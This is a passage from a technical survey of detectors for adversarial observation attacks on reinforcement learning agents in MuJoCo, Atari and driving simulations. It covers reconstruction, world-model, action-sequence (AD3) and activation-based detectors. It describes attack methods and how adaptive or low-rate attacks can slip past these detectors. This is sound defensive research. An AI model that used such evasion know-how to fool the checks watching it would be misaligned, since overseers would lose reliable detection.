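A detector can also reconstruct the observation it has just received. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, used this approach on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, from the one-legged Hopper to the human-like Humanoid. Each observation contains 11 to 376 physical measurements, depending on the robot, and no images. They defended two agents for each robot, one trained with PPO and one with TD3, a method that learns a single best action for each state.

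The detector is a variational autoencoder with a recurrent memory. Its encoder reads the sequence of observations and compresses it into a short random code $z_t$, and its decoder tries to rebuild the latest observation from codes of this kind. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(o_t \mid z_t)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, to keep the codes close to a simple reference distribution. Because Xiong and colleagues trained the detector only on clean play, it should reconstruct normal observations well and unusual ones badly. If $o'_t$ is the reconstruction, the detector raises an alarm when

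$$\max_i \big|o_{t,i} - o'_{t,i}\big| > C,$$

that is, when any single measurement is off by more than $C$. They chose $C$ to bring the share of missed attacks close to zero, then to make precision as high as possible without losing recall.

After an alarm, a second network of the same design, the denoiser, replaces the observation with an estimate of the clean one. Training the denoiser requires attacked observations, but Xiong and colleagues computed these from recorded data, so no robot had to fall during training. The policy stays unchanged.

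On clean observations, the detector's accuracy was at least 95% for every agent, which means a false positive rate of at most 5% per observation. For performance under attack, they reported the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

For the PPO agent on Hopper, the F1 score was 0.82 under one attack and 0.88 under another, with false negative rates of 0.00 and 0.01. These figures imply that about 31% and 21% of the alarms were false. In all other cases, the F1 score was above 0.94 and the detector missed less than 4% of the attacks.

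False alarms do little harm here, because the denoiser usually outputs something close to the true observation. The defended agents kept 91–100% of their normal return in clean play. Under attack, the benefit varied widely. The defense raised the TD3 agent's return on Humanoid from 585 to 5,130 under one attack, close to its normal level, but the defended PPO agent for the four-legged Ant reached only 1,042 under another, compared with 5,538 in clean play.

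None of the four attacks was universal, because each computed a new perturbation for every observation it changed. Each also attacked only when the agent's value estimate was low, which left other observations clean. If a fixed perturbation were present from the first step, the detector's memory would contain no clean observations. The autoencoder might then reconstruct the perturbation along with everything else, or the perturbation might still stand out because the autoencoder was trained on clean data. Tekgul and Marchal's universal attacks needed a bound of about 0.2 to be highly effective on two of the same tasks, compared with 0.10 and 0.15 in these tests. If the two groups scaled their measurements the same way, the larger perturbation would make detection easier.

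Xiong and colleagues also tested adaptive versions of the four attacks. Compared with the same attacks by an attacker unaware of the defence, the adaptive versions changed the agent's return by between −28% and +63%. The increases suggest that the adaptive attacks were weak, since an attacker who knows more could still use the original method. The main text and the appendix also describe the adaptive objective differently, so a stronger test might give a worse result for the defence.

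### Cleaning frames with diffusion models

Later defences for image-based agents focus more on cleaning the input than on deciding when to raise an alarm. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. The defence adds a little more noise to a perturbed Atari state, then runs several denoising steps to produce a set of plausible clean states. The reasoning is that an attack that adds noise to individual pixels almost always produces an image that the game could never generate.

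This approach should in principle suit universal perturbations. The game can't produce a frame with the fixed pattern on it, whether or not earlier frames carry the same pattern, so the cleaner doesn't have to rely on unperturbed earlier frames. If it also uses past frames, however, it may share some of the weakness of visual foresight.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, report that diffusion-based defences withstand several strong attacks, including PGD and PA-AD, even with large perturbation bounds. They attribute this to a weakness in the attacks, which make small changes to each pixel that barely alter what the picture shows, so the defences can recover the original content. Their own attack changes the content, for example by removing a pedestrian from a driving scene. It cut returns by more than half in various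 environments despite the defences.

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) found that automated methods can detect existing attacks on observations because those attacks are not designed to stay statistically close to normal play. Attacks with that constraint were much harder to detect, both for automated detectors and for people in a small study. The universal perturbations in the Atari experiments have no such constraint, so a detector that learns what normal frames look like could still detect them.

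### Detectors built on world models

Agents such as DreamerV3 learn a world model that predicts how their environment will develop, which a detector could also use. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) notes that developers usually discard this model after training. It proposes keeping the model running and using its prediction error over the next few time steps to measure how far to trust the agent's decisions.

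The most detailed Atari results come from Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, who built a detector on DreamerV2. At each step, the model has a memory $h_t$ of the past and receives a frame $x_t$. From these it computes probabilities for a compact code $z_t$ that describes the current situation. Writing $p$ for the probabilities based on both memory and frame, the detector raises an alarm when

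$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big) > D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_0)\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_0,x_t)\big),$$

where $h_0$ is an empty memory. The left side measures surprise, or how much the frame changes what the model expected from memory. The right side measures how much the frame helps a model that has no memory at all. In normal play the surprise is small and the frame is informative, so the inequality does not hold. The comparison needs no hand-tuned threshold, which matters because a defender can't tune a threshold for an attack nobody has seen.

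The detector's false positive rate was at most 1% on unmodified versions of Boxing, Kangaroo, Freeway and Seaquest, compared with 17% to 43% for an older detector based on an ensemble of predictors. Zollicoffer and colleagues then changed the rules or appearance of the games. When they made the cars in Freeway invisible, recoloured them or froze them, the detector flagged the change almost at once, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.98. When a fighter in Boxing could use only one arm, detection took an average of 53 steps and the area under the curve was 0.71.

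Like a universal perturbation, these changes persist, but they are far larger than a couple of grey levels and nobody designed them to fool the agent. The tests on simulated robots are a better guide to small disturbances. With strong noise, the area under the curve was 0.91 for a walking robot and at least 0.99 for the other three tasks. With weak noise, it fell to between 0.57 and 0.85. A computed perturbation may disturb the model more than noise of the same size, and so be easier to detect, but these experiments don't show whether it does.

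An attack can also mislead the world model itself. *WMAttack* (2026) warns that corrupted observations may distort the model's internal state and predictions, with errors that build up over time. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for Dreamer-type agents, includes attacks on the model's internal state and on the consistency of its predictions. Visual foresight probably has the same problem with past frames, since the memory $h_t$ also comes from whatever the agent has received. The comparison with an empty memory may help, because one of its terms depends only on the current frame.

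*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2026) uses a world model's surprise to judge which parts of an observation are likely to be noise, so that the agent can keep acting when some of its input is corrupted. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) tests a detector for LingBot-VA, a robot system that imagines future frames before it acts. The detector measures how large a correction the model's own denoiser would make to the imagined frames. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 62% of attacks with a bound of 0.1 and all attacks with bounds of 0.2 and 0.4. These bounds apparently apply to the model's compressed image code, so they aren't comparable with the pixel bounds on Atari. An adaptive attacker could make the detector worse than guessing, with an area under the curve below 0.5, but this reduced the damage to the imagined frames by 77%.

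## Detection from the sequence of actions: AD3

Tekgul and Marchal's Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD3) records only the agent's actions. It ignores the images, which the attacker may already have altered and which detectors that predict or reconstruct frames have to use. AD3 relies on their observation that, in trained agents, the probability that one action follows another stays much the same from one clean game to the next, and attacks disturb it.

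AD3 should work well against universal perturbations, because a fixed pattern often pushes the agent towards the same action repeatedly, as in Korkmaz's tests on CrazyClimber. It also takes little compute. For Pong's six actions it needs a table of 36 counts, with no second network and no access to the agent's weights. But it needs a limited set of actions to count, so it doesn't apply directly to simulated robots, whose actions are lists of real numbers.

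### Recording the agent's habits

Before deployment, the agent plays $k_1 = 12$ episodes in a safe environment. AD3 saves every action and counts how often each action $a$ comes directly after each action $b$. If this count is $N(b,a)$, the estimated probability of $a$ after $b$ is

$$P(a \mid b) = \frac{N(b,a)}{\sum_{a'} N(b,a')}.$$

This is a bigram model, which simple language programs use to predict a word from the one before it. Tekgul and Marchal call its table of probabilities the learned conditional action probability distribution.

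Counting pairs of consecutive actions gives more information than counting each action separately. Suppose one agent repeatedly moves up for four steps and then down for four, while another alternates between up and down at every step. Both move up half the time, but the first agent follows "up" with another "up" in three cases out of four, and the second never does.

The agent then plays $k_2 = 24$ more clean episodes, which AD3 uses to set its threshold. At each decision step, AD3 builds a table from the episode's actions so far and measures how far this table diverges from the learned one. The threshold is a chosen percentile $p$ of all these measurements, so $p = 100$ sets it to the largest divergence in any of the 24 episodes, and $p = 90$ leaves a tenth of the measurements above it.

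Setting $p = 100$ gives some protection against false alarms. If clean episodes are statistically alike, a 25th episode has a 1 in 25 chance of containing the highest divergence of the 25. Only about 4% of clean episodes should exceed the threshold at any point, and fewer should stay above it for long. With $p = 90$, the measurements above the threshold could fill two or three whole episodes out of 24.

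During deployment, AD3 starts a new table with each episode and updates it after every action. It ignores the first $t_1$ decision steps, because a table built from a few actions is unreliable. After that, it raises an alarm if the divergence stays high during a window of $t_2$ steps.

### Measuring the divergence

AD3 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for an observed distribution $P$ and a learned distribution $Q$ is

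$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

Take an invented game with two actions, "stay" and "move". In clean play, the agent follows "stay" with another "stay" 90% of the time and with "move" 10% of the time. In the current episode, the split is 50–50. The divergence is

$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. In terms of evidence, each further action from the new distribution multiplies the odds in favour of "50–50" over "90–10" by about $e^{0.51} = 1.67$ on average, so a few dozen actions are enough to tell the two apart.

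The result depends on the direction of the comparison. Swapping the two distributions gives a divergence of only 0.37 nats. Tekgul and Marchal do not state which direction they used, or how they combined the separate distributions for each previous action. A natural choice is to average them, weighted by how often each previous action occurred in the current episode.

Pairs that never occur in the clean recordings have a learned probability of zero, so a single occurrence during play would make the divergence infinite in the direction used above. Programs usually prevent this by adding a small number to every count, but the paper doesn't describe such a step. The way AD3 handles these pairs could affect the results, since an attack may well produce some of them.

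A high divergence can also have causes other than an attack. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the measure as a way to detect both adversarial conditions and ordinary drift in the data. A change in the game's speed or a faulty camera could alter the agent's pattern of actions, and training the agent further would make the learned table out of date.

### How long the divergence must stay high

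The remaining parameter, $r$, is ambiguous. According to the paper's text, AD3 raises an alarm when the divergence exceeds the threshold "by r% or more" during the window, which would make $r$ the size of the excess. But the values in the parameter table run from 0.6 to 1.0, and an excess of 1% or less would be too small to matter.

These values make more sense as the fraction of steps in the window at which the divergence must exceed the threshold. With $r = 0.9$ and a window of 200 steps, the divergence would have to exceed the threshold at 180 steps. This reading also explains why no value is larger than 1.0.

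Tekgul and Marchal searched over combinations of parameters for each agent and kept the one with the best F1 score:

| Game and agent | $p$ | $r$ | Steps skipped ($t_1$) | Window ($t_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, all three agents | 100 | 0.9 | 400 | 200 |
| Freeway, DQN | 95 | 0.8 | 400 | 200 |
| Freeway, A2C | 100 | 1.0 | 400 | 200 |
| Freeway, PPO | 90 | 0.9 | 200 | 200 |
| Breakout, DQN | 97 | 0.6 | 60 | 40 |
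| Breakout, A2C | 100 | 0.8 | 60 | 40 |
| Breakout, PPO | 97 | 0.8 | 60 | 40 |

Computing an F1 score requires attacked games, so the tuning used information that a defender facing an unknown attack wouldn't have. The paper also doesn't mention separate games for tuning and testing. If it used the same games for both, the reported scores are too high. This is less of a concern because each agent has one set of parameters for all five attacks, and the three Pong agents share the same set.

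The delay can be calculated from the last two columns. At 15 decisions a second, skipping 400 steps and then filling a window of 200 takes 600 steps, or 40 seconds of play. The PPO agent on Freeway needs 400 steps, about 27 seconds, and the Breakout agents need 100 steps, just under 7 seconds. For an attack that begins with the episode, these are the shortest possible delays if AD3 waits for the window to fill. It can be slightly faster if it can raise the alarm as soon as the required share of the window is above the threshold. The paper doesn't report when the alarms actually came or what the score was by then.

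### Results by game, agent and attack

The tests, in a paper that Tekgul and Marchal last revised in September 2022, used the nine agents and five attacks described earlier, with a bound of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale. AD3 gives one verdict for each episode, so precision and recall count episodes, not frames. Each cell gives precision first, then recall:

| Game and agent | FGSM | OSFW | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
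|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, all three agents | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Freeway, DQN | 1.0 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Freeway, A2C | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Freeway, PPO | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.6 |
| Breakout, DQN | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
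| Breakout, A2C | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Breakout, PPO | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 1.0 |

On Pong, AD3 raised no false alarms and detected every attack, including OSFW(U), which visual foresight had failed to stop in the same game. On Freeway, it also raised no false alarms but missed some attacked games in three of the fifteen combinations. All the reported false alarms came from Breakout.

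These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that AD3 detects all known adversarial perturbations against such agents. Tekgul and Marchal give a more accurate summary in their conference slides. They call AD3 effective on Pong, less effective on Freeway and ineffective on Breakout, where it has a high false positive rate for the DQN and PPO agents.

The slides give no figure for that rate, but the table allows an estimate. Tekgul and Marchal report ten episodes per test without saying how many clean ones they included. If each test had ten attacked and ten clean games, a precision of 0.7 with full recall means four or five false alarms in the ten clean games, and a precision of 0.8 means two or three. For PPO on Breakout, the precision is 1.0 in the FGSM test and 0.8 in the others, although the detector and its settings are the same. An attack can't cause false alarms in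 clean games, so the difference is probably chance variation between small sets of games.

Some of AD3's success on Pong may come from detecting changes that do no harm. AD3 counts Pong's duplicate actions separately. If a perturbation makes the agent switch between two versions of "up", the paddle moves as before, but the table of action pairs changes. This helps AD3 detect that something has disturbed the agent, but an alarm doesn't prove that the agent is playing badly.

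### Attacks that change few actions

AD3 has difficulty detecting attacks that leave most of the agent's actions unchanged, as OSFW(U) did in some of the PPO agent's Freeway games. It missed the attack in four of the ten games.

The divergence falls much faster than the share of affected actions, as the two-action example shows. There, the attack moved the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, for a divergence of 0.51 nats. If the attack affects only a quarter of the steps that follow "stay", the overall probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the divergence is

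$$0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.04 \text{ nats}.$$

Reducing the effect on the actions to a quarter thus reduces the divergence to less than a tenth. For small changes, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of that fraction, so it can easily fall below the threshold.

On Freeway, these misses did little damage, because the PPO agent kept a high return under OSFW(U). Breakout is more worrying. There, Tekgul and Marchal report that OSFW(U) also changed only 20–30% of the actions but was still an effective attack. The lowest scores in the table, 0.2 for both precision and recall, belong to this attack on the DQN agent. (The discussion in the appendix attributes the low scores to the PPO agent, for which the table gives 0.8 and 1.0, so one of the two must be wrong.)

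Tekgul and Marchal say that all the combinations with low recall had a low rate of changed actions. This is hard to accept for FGSM against the DQN agent on Freeway, where AD3 missed two of ten attacked games. That attack stopped the agent from crossing the road at all, so it presumably changed much of the agent's behaviour. The agent may still have behaved normally in some respects that the table of pairs captures, such as holding the same action for long periods, but the paper doesn't give the action sequences needed to check this.

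### Games that end too soon

In Breakout, an attacked agent can lose all its lives in as few as 112 decision steps, or about seven and a half seconds. A detector that needs 600 steps could not finish before such a game ends. This explains why the tuned wait is much shorter for Breakout, leaving AD3 just 12 steps before the shortest games end.

The shorter wait means that AD3 has to judge a table that is still noisy. Statistical theory gives a rough idea of how noisy. If an agent has $m$ possible actions and the episode has lasted $n$ steps, random variation alone produces an average divergence from the true table of about

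$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2n} \text{ nats},$$

provided that every pair occurs reasonably often. For Breakout's four actions, this is 0.10 nats after 60 steps, 0.06 after 100, and 0.004 after 1,500. Every clean episode therefore starts with a high divergence, which falls as the table fills up.

Tekgul and Marchal blame this early instability for the false alarms. The choice of percentile probably made them more common. AD3 takes a measurement at each step after the 60th, so if a good agent's clean game lasts 1,500 steps, the highest 3% of the measurements come from about 43 steps. If the divergence falls steadily, these are the steps immediately after the 60th, and they cover the whole first window of 40. With $p = 97$, a clean game could then trigger an alarm almost as soon as AD3 starts checking for attacks.

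The results fit this explanation fairly well. The Breakout agents with false alarms, DQN and PPO, had $p = 97$. The A2C agent had $p = 100$, which takes the high early measurements into account, and it had no false alarms. The higher $p$ slightly reduced recall, though, since AD3 missed two of the A2C agent's ten games under UAP-S.

The published version of AD3 uses a single threshold for all steps. A threshold that changes during the episode might work better. AD3 could compare the divergence at each step with that of clean games at the same step, which would allow for noise early in the game without making the detector too tolerant later. However, 100 actions would still provide less information than 600.

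### Abandoning the game after an alarm

AD3 only reports that the episode as a whole looks abnormal. It can't repair the agent's decisions, which is what visual foresight is meant to do. Tekgul and Marchal suggest that an agent in a game it can lose should suspend play after an alarm.

They tested this idea with the DQN agent on Pong, over ten games for each attack. A game counted as lost if the computer opponent reached 21 points first and AD3 had not raised an alarm before then. (The text joins these two conditions with "or", which would turn every clean game without an alarm into a loss. The caption of the table makes the intended rule clear.) Without a defence, the agent lost every attacked game and no clean ones. The table gives the number of games out of ten that it lost with each defence, first at a bound of 0.01 and then at 0.02 (on the 0-to-1 scale):

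| Attack | Visual foresight | SA-MDP | AD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| FGSM | 0, then 0 | 0, then 9 | 0, then 0 |
| OSFW | 10, then 10 | 0, then 10 | 0, then 0 |
| UAP-S | 0, then 0 | 0, then 10 | 0, then 0 |
| UAP-O | 2, then 3 | 0, then 10 | 0, then 0 |
| OSFW(U) | 10, then 10 | 0, then 10 | 0, then 0 |

AD3 is the only defence with no losses at either bound, but only because the scoring rule doesn't count an abandoned game as a loss. At a bound of 0.01, the hardened SA-MDP agent also had no losses, but it kept playing and won, while the agent with AD3 stopped playing. The conference slides describe AD3's response as suspending or forfeiting the episode, and in most competitions a forfeit is a loss.

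The number of losses also doesn't measure false alarms. A detector that raised an alarm early in every game, clean or attacked, would have no losses. AD3's perfect precision on Pong suggests that it didn't do this, but that evidence comes from the detection tests, not the loss count. A fairer comparison would also report how many games the agent finished and how many it won.

Whether stopping the game defeats the attack depends on the attacker's goal. Tekgul and Marchal define the goal of an untargeted attack as making the agent fail its task or complete it unacceptably badly. An agent that abandons every attacked game fails its task, so the attacker still succeeds by this definition. Starting a new game triggers another alarm as long as the perturbation remains.

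Stopping is worthwhile when a bad result is worse than no result and the agent can stop safely. A program that bets money on each game would be better off if it stopped playing. An agent driving a vehicle in traffic can't simply stop acting, and 40 seconds of bad decisions before the alarm could be far too long. In Freeway, the score only goes up, so stopping early saves nothing, which is why the experiment used only Pong.

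Tekgul and Marchal recommend combining AD3 with a defence that keeps the agent playing well, so that the agent stops only when this defence fails. This is sensible, because at a bound of 0.02 the hardened agent lost almost every attacked game, and an alarm would have helped. But the experiment tests each defence separately, and the combination might behave differently. Visual foresight changes some of the agent's actions even in clean play, and a hardened agent has its own pattern of actions, so AD3 would have to learn its table from the defended agent. A defence that restores some of the normal actions would also reduce the divergence, which could hide an attack that still does damage.

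### The assumption of a constant attack

AD3 assumes that the attacker perturbs the agent's input throughout the episode. Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could escape detection by attacking less often, but argue that this would also make the attack less effective. They didn't test such an attacker, so the perfect scores on Pong apply only to attacks not designed to evade AD3.

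The trade-off may favour the attacker more than this argument suggests. Kos and Song found in 2017 that the timing of a perturbation can matter more than the number of perturbed frames, but AD3 gives every pair of actions the same weight, whether the ball is about to pass the paddle or is moving away from it. It also keeps all the actions of an episode in one table, which lets long periods of clean play dilute the evidence of an attack.

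Attacks that steer the agent towards a particular state by perturbing only a few frames raise the same difficulty, and Tekgul and Marchal leave them to future work. CopyCAT differs because it controls the agent at every step. AD3 compares the agent with its own clean games, not with a general standard of good play. It might therefore detect that a DQN agent has started to play like Rainbow, even though the score improves, if the two agents' action sequences differ enough.

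## Detection from the agent's internal activations

AD3 can raise an alarm only after an attack has changed enough of the agent's actions to alter the action counts it tracks. The activations inside the agent's network change with the first perturbed frame, even if the action stays the same. The network already computes these activations for every decision, so a detector that reads them doesn't have to predict the next frame or wait for the agent to behave oddly. The detector does need access to the network and a record of activations from clean play.

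Normal activations are hard to define because they vary with the situation in the game. A detector has to distinguish the activations an attack produces from all the normal ones.

### A detector for a simulated driver

*Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, reports the fullest test of this approach on a reinforcement learning agent. (The paper dates from December 2022 or later, because it cites a survey from that month.) They trained a PPO agent to drive on a simulated highway rather than play an Atari game. The agent's input is a table of the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, not images, and it chooses among five actions: move one lane left, move one lane right, speed up, slow down, or carry on.

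The attacker picks an action and uses targeted PGD, with 20 gradient steps, to find a change to the input that makes the agent take it. One attack always targets "slower", so the car stops in its lane. Another always targets "faster", and the third alternates between the two lane changes. The goal resembles CopyCAT's, but the attacker computes a new perturbation for every state, and Pintor and colleagues didn't test a fixed pattern.

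The actor network has two hidden layers of 256 units each. The detector reads all 512 activations, $z_1$ from the first layer and $z_2$ from the second, and raises an alarm when an anomaly score $g$ exceeds a threshold:

$$g(z_1, z_2) > \rho.$$

The detector learns what is normal from 500 clean samples, each from a random step of a different drive, because neighbouring steps of one drive are too similar. It first rescales every activation to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Pintor and colleagues left attacks out of the training data because detectors trained on known attacks tend to be less reliable against new ones.

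They compared eleven standard methods for computing $g$, with default settings. For instance, a one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the clean samples, and the nearest-neighbour method measures how far a new sample lies from the closest clean ones. The test set for each attack contained 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked samples. Eight methods had an area under the ROC curve of 1.00 on all three attacks, and a ninth had 0.99.

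The weakest method, with an area of 0.90 to 0.91, builds a separate histogram for each activation and ignores how activations vary together. Part of the evidence of an attack therefore probably lies in unusual combinations of activations that look normal one at a time. The second-weakest, at 0.94, has to estimate how every pair of the 512 activations varies together, and 500 samples are too few to do this well. Pintor and colleagues instead suggest that this method does worse because the activations have skewed distributions.

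These near-perfect scores are for the largest perturbation bound in the paper, an overall length ($\ell_2$ norm) of 3.0 with inputs between 0 and 1. The paper doesn't give the number of vehicles in the input table. If there were five, the input would contain 20 numbers, and a perturbation of length 3.0 spread evenly would change each by about two thirds of its range. The paper gives no detection scores for the smaller bounds, which went down to 0.5.

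The sampling may also have made detection easier. The attacked samples came from random steps of attacked drives, when the car might already have been stopped in its lane or driving far too fast. Even correct sensor readings would have produced unusual activations in such situations. Testing the detector on clean readings from the same situations would show how much of the score comes from the perturbation.

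Pintor and colleagues then let the detector stop the car, using the one-class support vector machine with $\rho$ set for a false positive rate of 10%. They ended the drive at the first alarm, as if the car had pulled into an emergency lane. They report that this prevented the crashes the attacks had caused. But a drive can last 40 steps, so at this rate a full clean drive would contain four false alarms on average, and most clean drives would end early. The results include no clean drives with the detector on, so they don't show how often the car would reach the end. The count of lost Pong games under AD3 has the same weakness.

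No test included an adaptive attacker. Pintor and colleagues suggest also giving the detector the agent's sequence of actions, which is the kind of evidence AD3 uses.

### Distance from the activations of each action

*A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes a single measure for Atari games to detect random noise, adversarial perturbations and states from outside the game. The method groups clean states by the action the agent chose and models the activations for each action as a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. It treats a new state as suspicious if its activations lie far from all of these distributions.

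The distance has to allow for the shape of the clouds. Let $z$ be the activations in the network's last hidden layer, $\mu_a$ their average over clean states in which the agent chose action $a$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. If all actions share the same $\Sigma$, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cloud is

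$$M(s) = \min_a\, (z - \mu_a)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z - \mu_a).$$

For example, a network might have two unrelated units whose standard deviations in clean play are 1 and 0.1. Moving the first unit 0.5 away from its average gives a squared distance of $0.5^2/1^2 = 0.25$, while moving the second by the same amount gives $0.5^2/0.1^2 = 25$. If the clouds are Gaussian, the squared distance from a state to the centre of its own cloud follows a chi-squared distribution. With two units, only 5% of clean states exceed 5.99, so a detector with this threshold would flag only the second change. The measure is therefore most sensitive to changes that rarely occur in clean play.

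The detector can miss an attack because $M(s)$ takes the minimum over actions. Suppose a perturbation moves a state's activations from the middle of the "up" cloud to the middle of the "down" cloud. The agent makes the wrong move, but $M(s)$ stays small because the activations look like those of an ordinary state in which moving down is right. The detector works only if the perturbed activations differ from those of every action in clean play.

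The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful, since many networks set negative activations to zero, which piles up values at one point. Zhang et al. (2024), in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the published version of this work, add a threshold that doesn't depend on it. (They are a different group from the one that developed SA-MDP.) The technique, conformal inference, sets the threshold from the ranking of clean scores. For a false positive rate of at most $\alpha$, the defender collects scores from $n$ clean states and uses the one at rank

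$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. With 999 clean scores and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 950th.

This guarantee holds for any distribution, provided that the new clean state is statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones. In a game, the false-alarm rate can hold on average but be far off in a single episode. Consecutive states share three of their four frames, so if one clean state exceeds the threshold, the next probably does too. False alarms then come in bursts, with many in some episodes and none in others.

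The 2024 version extends the tests to classical control tasks and driving. The Atari tests used adversarial states from FGSM, which computes a separate perturbation for each state, so they don't measure how far a universal perturbation moves the activations.

### HyperNeuron and the trace of a fixed pattern

Universal perturbations may be easier to detect from activations than per-state ones. In Korkmaz's linear model, a fixed pattern changes each action's score by the same amount in every state. It also shifts each weighted sum in the network's first layer by the same amount in every state, before any non-linear step. The shift becomes less regular after that, because many networks set negative sums to zero, which hides it in units that stay off, and later layers mix it with the content of the frame. But a pattern that changes the output in many different states must still have a fairly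 consistent effect in the later layers.

*Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) describes HyperNeuron, a detector based on a similar idea. Co and colleagues expected universal perturbations to cause unusually strong activations, because one pattern has to override the content of many images. They built HyperNeuron for image classifiers and for software that finds advertisements on web pages, and didn't test it on game agents.

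HyperNeuron reads one layer of the network. A convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, each showing where in the image a certain feature occurs. HyperNeuron reduces each map $j$ to one number $A_j(x)$, either the average or the standard deviation of its values. This saves a great deal of memory: the full activations of one layer for 100 images can take up 22 gigabytes, and the reduced ones take 0.6 megabytes. It then compares each number with its average $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ over clean images:

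$$Z_j(x) = \frac{A_j(x) - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

If a map has an average value of 0.40 in clean images, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a value of 0.60 gives a score of 4. HyperNeuron averages only a preset percentage of the highest scores and raises an alarm when this average exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from clean images and the desired false positive rate.

The main tests used ResNet50, a standard classifier, with 50,000 training images for the clean baseline and 50,000 other images for testing. Under a universal perturbation of up to 8 grey levels out of 255 (0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale), the network misclassified 83.5% of the images, compared with 24% without an attack. HyperNeuron separated perturbed from clean images with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95. For five targeted perturbations of up to 10 grey levels, which pushed 71–86% of images towards one chosen label, the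 area was between 0.94 and 0.99.

Patterns that were harder to detect also fooled the classifier less often, which Co and colleagues describe as a trade-off for the attacker between detectability and universality. The trade-off persisted to some extent when the attacker took the detector into account, although such attacks recovered about half of the original success rate on average.

Co and colleagues also tested adversarial patches, which are conspicuous stickers that cover part of the image. The layer that worked best for whole-image patterns was almost useless against patches, so they added a second detector that reads a later layer. They set each for a false positive rate of 5% and discarded every flagged image:

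| Share of images | No detector | Whole-image detector only | Both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image pattern, misclassified and not flagged | 80.3% | 14.4% | 13.5% |
| Patch, misclassified and not flagged | 88.7% | 86.6% | 11.1% |
| Clean, correctly classified and not flagged | 76.1% | 73.6% | 72.9% |

The middle column shows how much the results depend on the choice of layer. Co and colleagues ran attacks on the network and picked the layer that gave the best detection. For patches, they chose the layer using the same kind of attack as in the test, so those results are probably somewhat optimistic. A defender choosing a layer would have to guess what kind of perturbation to expect.

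The two detectors should be fast enough for use in a game. Together they added 0.86 milliseconds per image to the 1.18 that ResNet50 needs. These times are averages over batches of 64 images, and a game agent processes one state at a time, which is usually less efficient. But even the extra time for a whole batch, 55 milliseconds, is less than the 67 milliseconds between an Atari agent's decisions. The agent's network is also much smaller than ResNet50.

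The tests on web pages come closer to the small perturbations used on Atari. A perturbation with a bound of 1, presumably one grey level out of 255, halved the number of advertisements the software found. HyperNeuron detected it with an area under the curve above 0.99. However, the attacker had covered the page with copies of one small pattern, which may have made detection easier. Averaging over a feature map adds up the effects of all the copies, while the effects of a pattern that varies across the screen may partly cancel.

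It is hard to predict how well HyperNeuron would work on an Atari agent. Clean frames of one game resemble each other far more than photographs do, so the standard deviations $\sigma_j$ should be smaller and a constant shift should stand out more. But the perturbation can also be smaller, since the bound that ruined agents' play on Pong was 0.01, about a third of the 0.031 used on photographs. The clean activations also change during a game. In Breakout, the bricks gradually disappear, and a baseline that covers both a full wall and an empty one must allow more variation, which makes a perturbation harder to detect.

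### Hidden triggers in a backdoored agent

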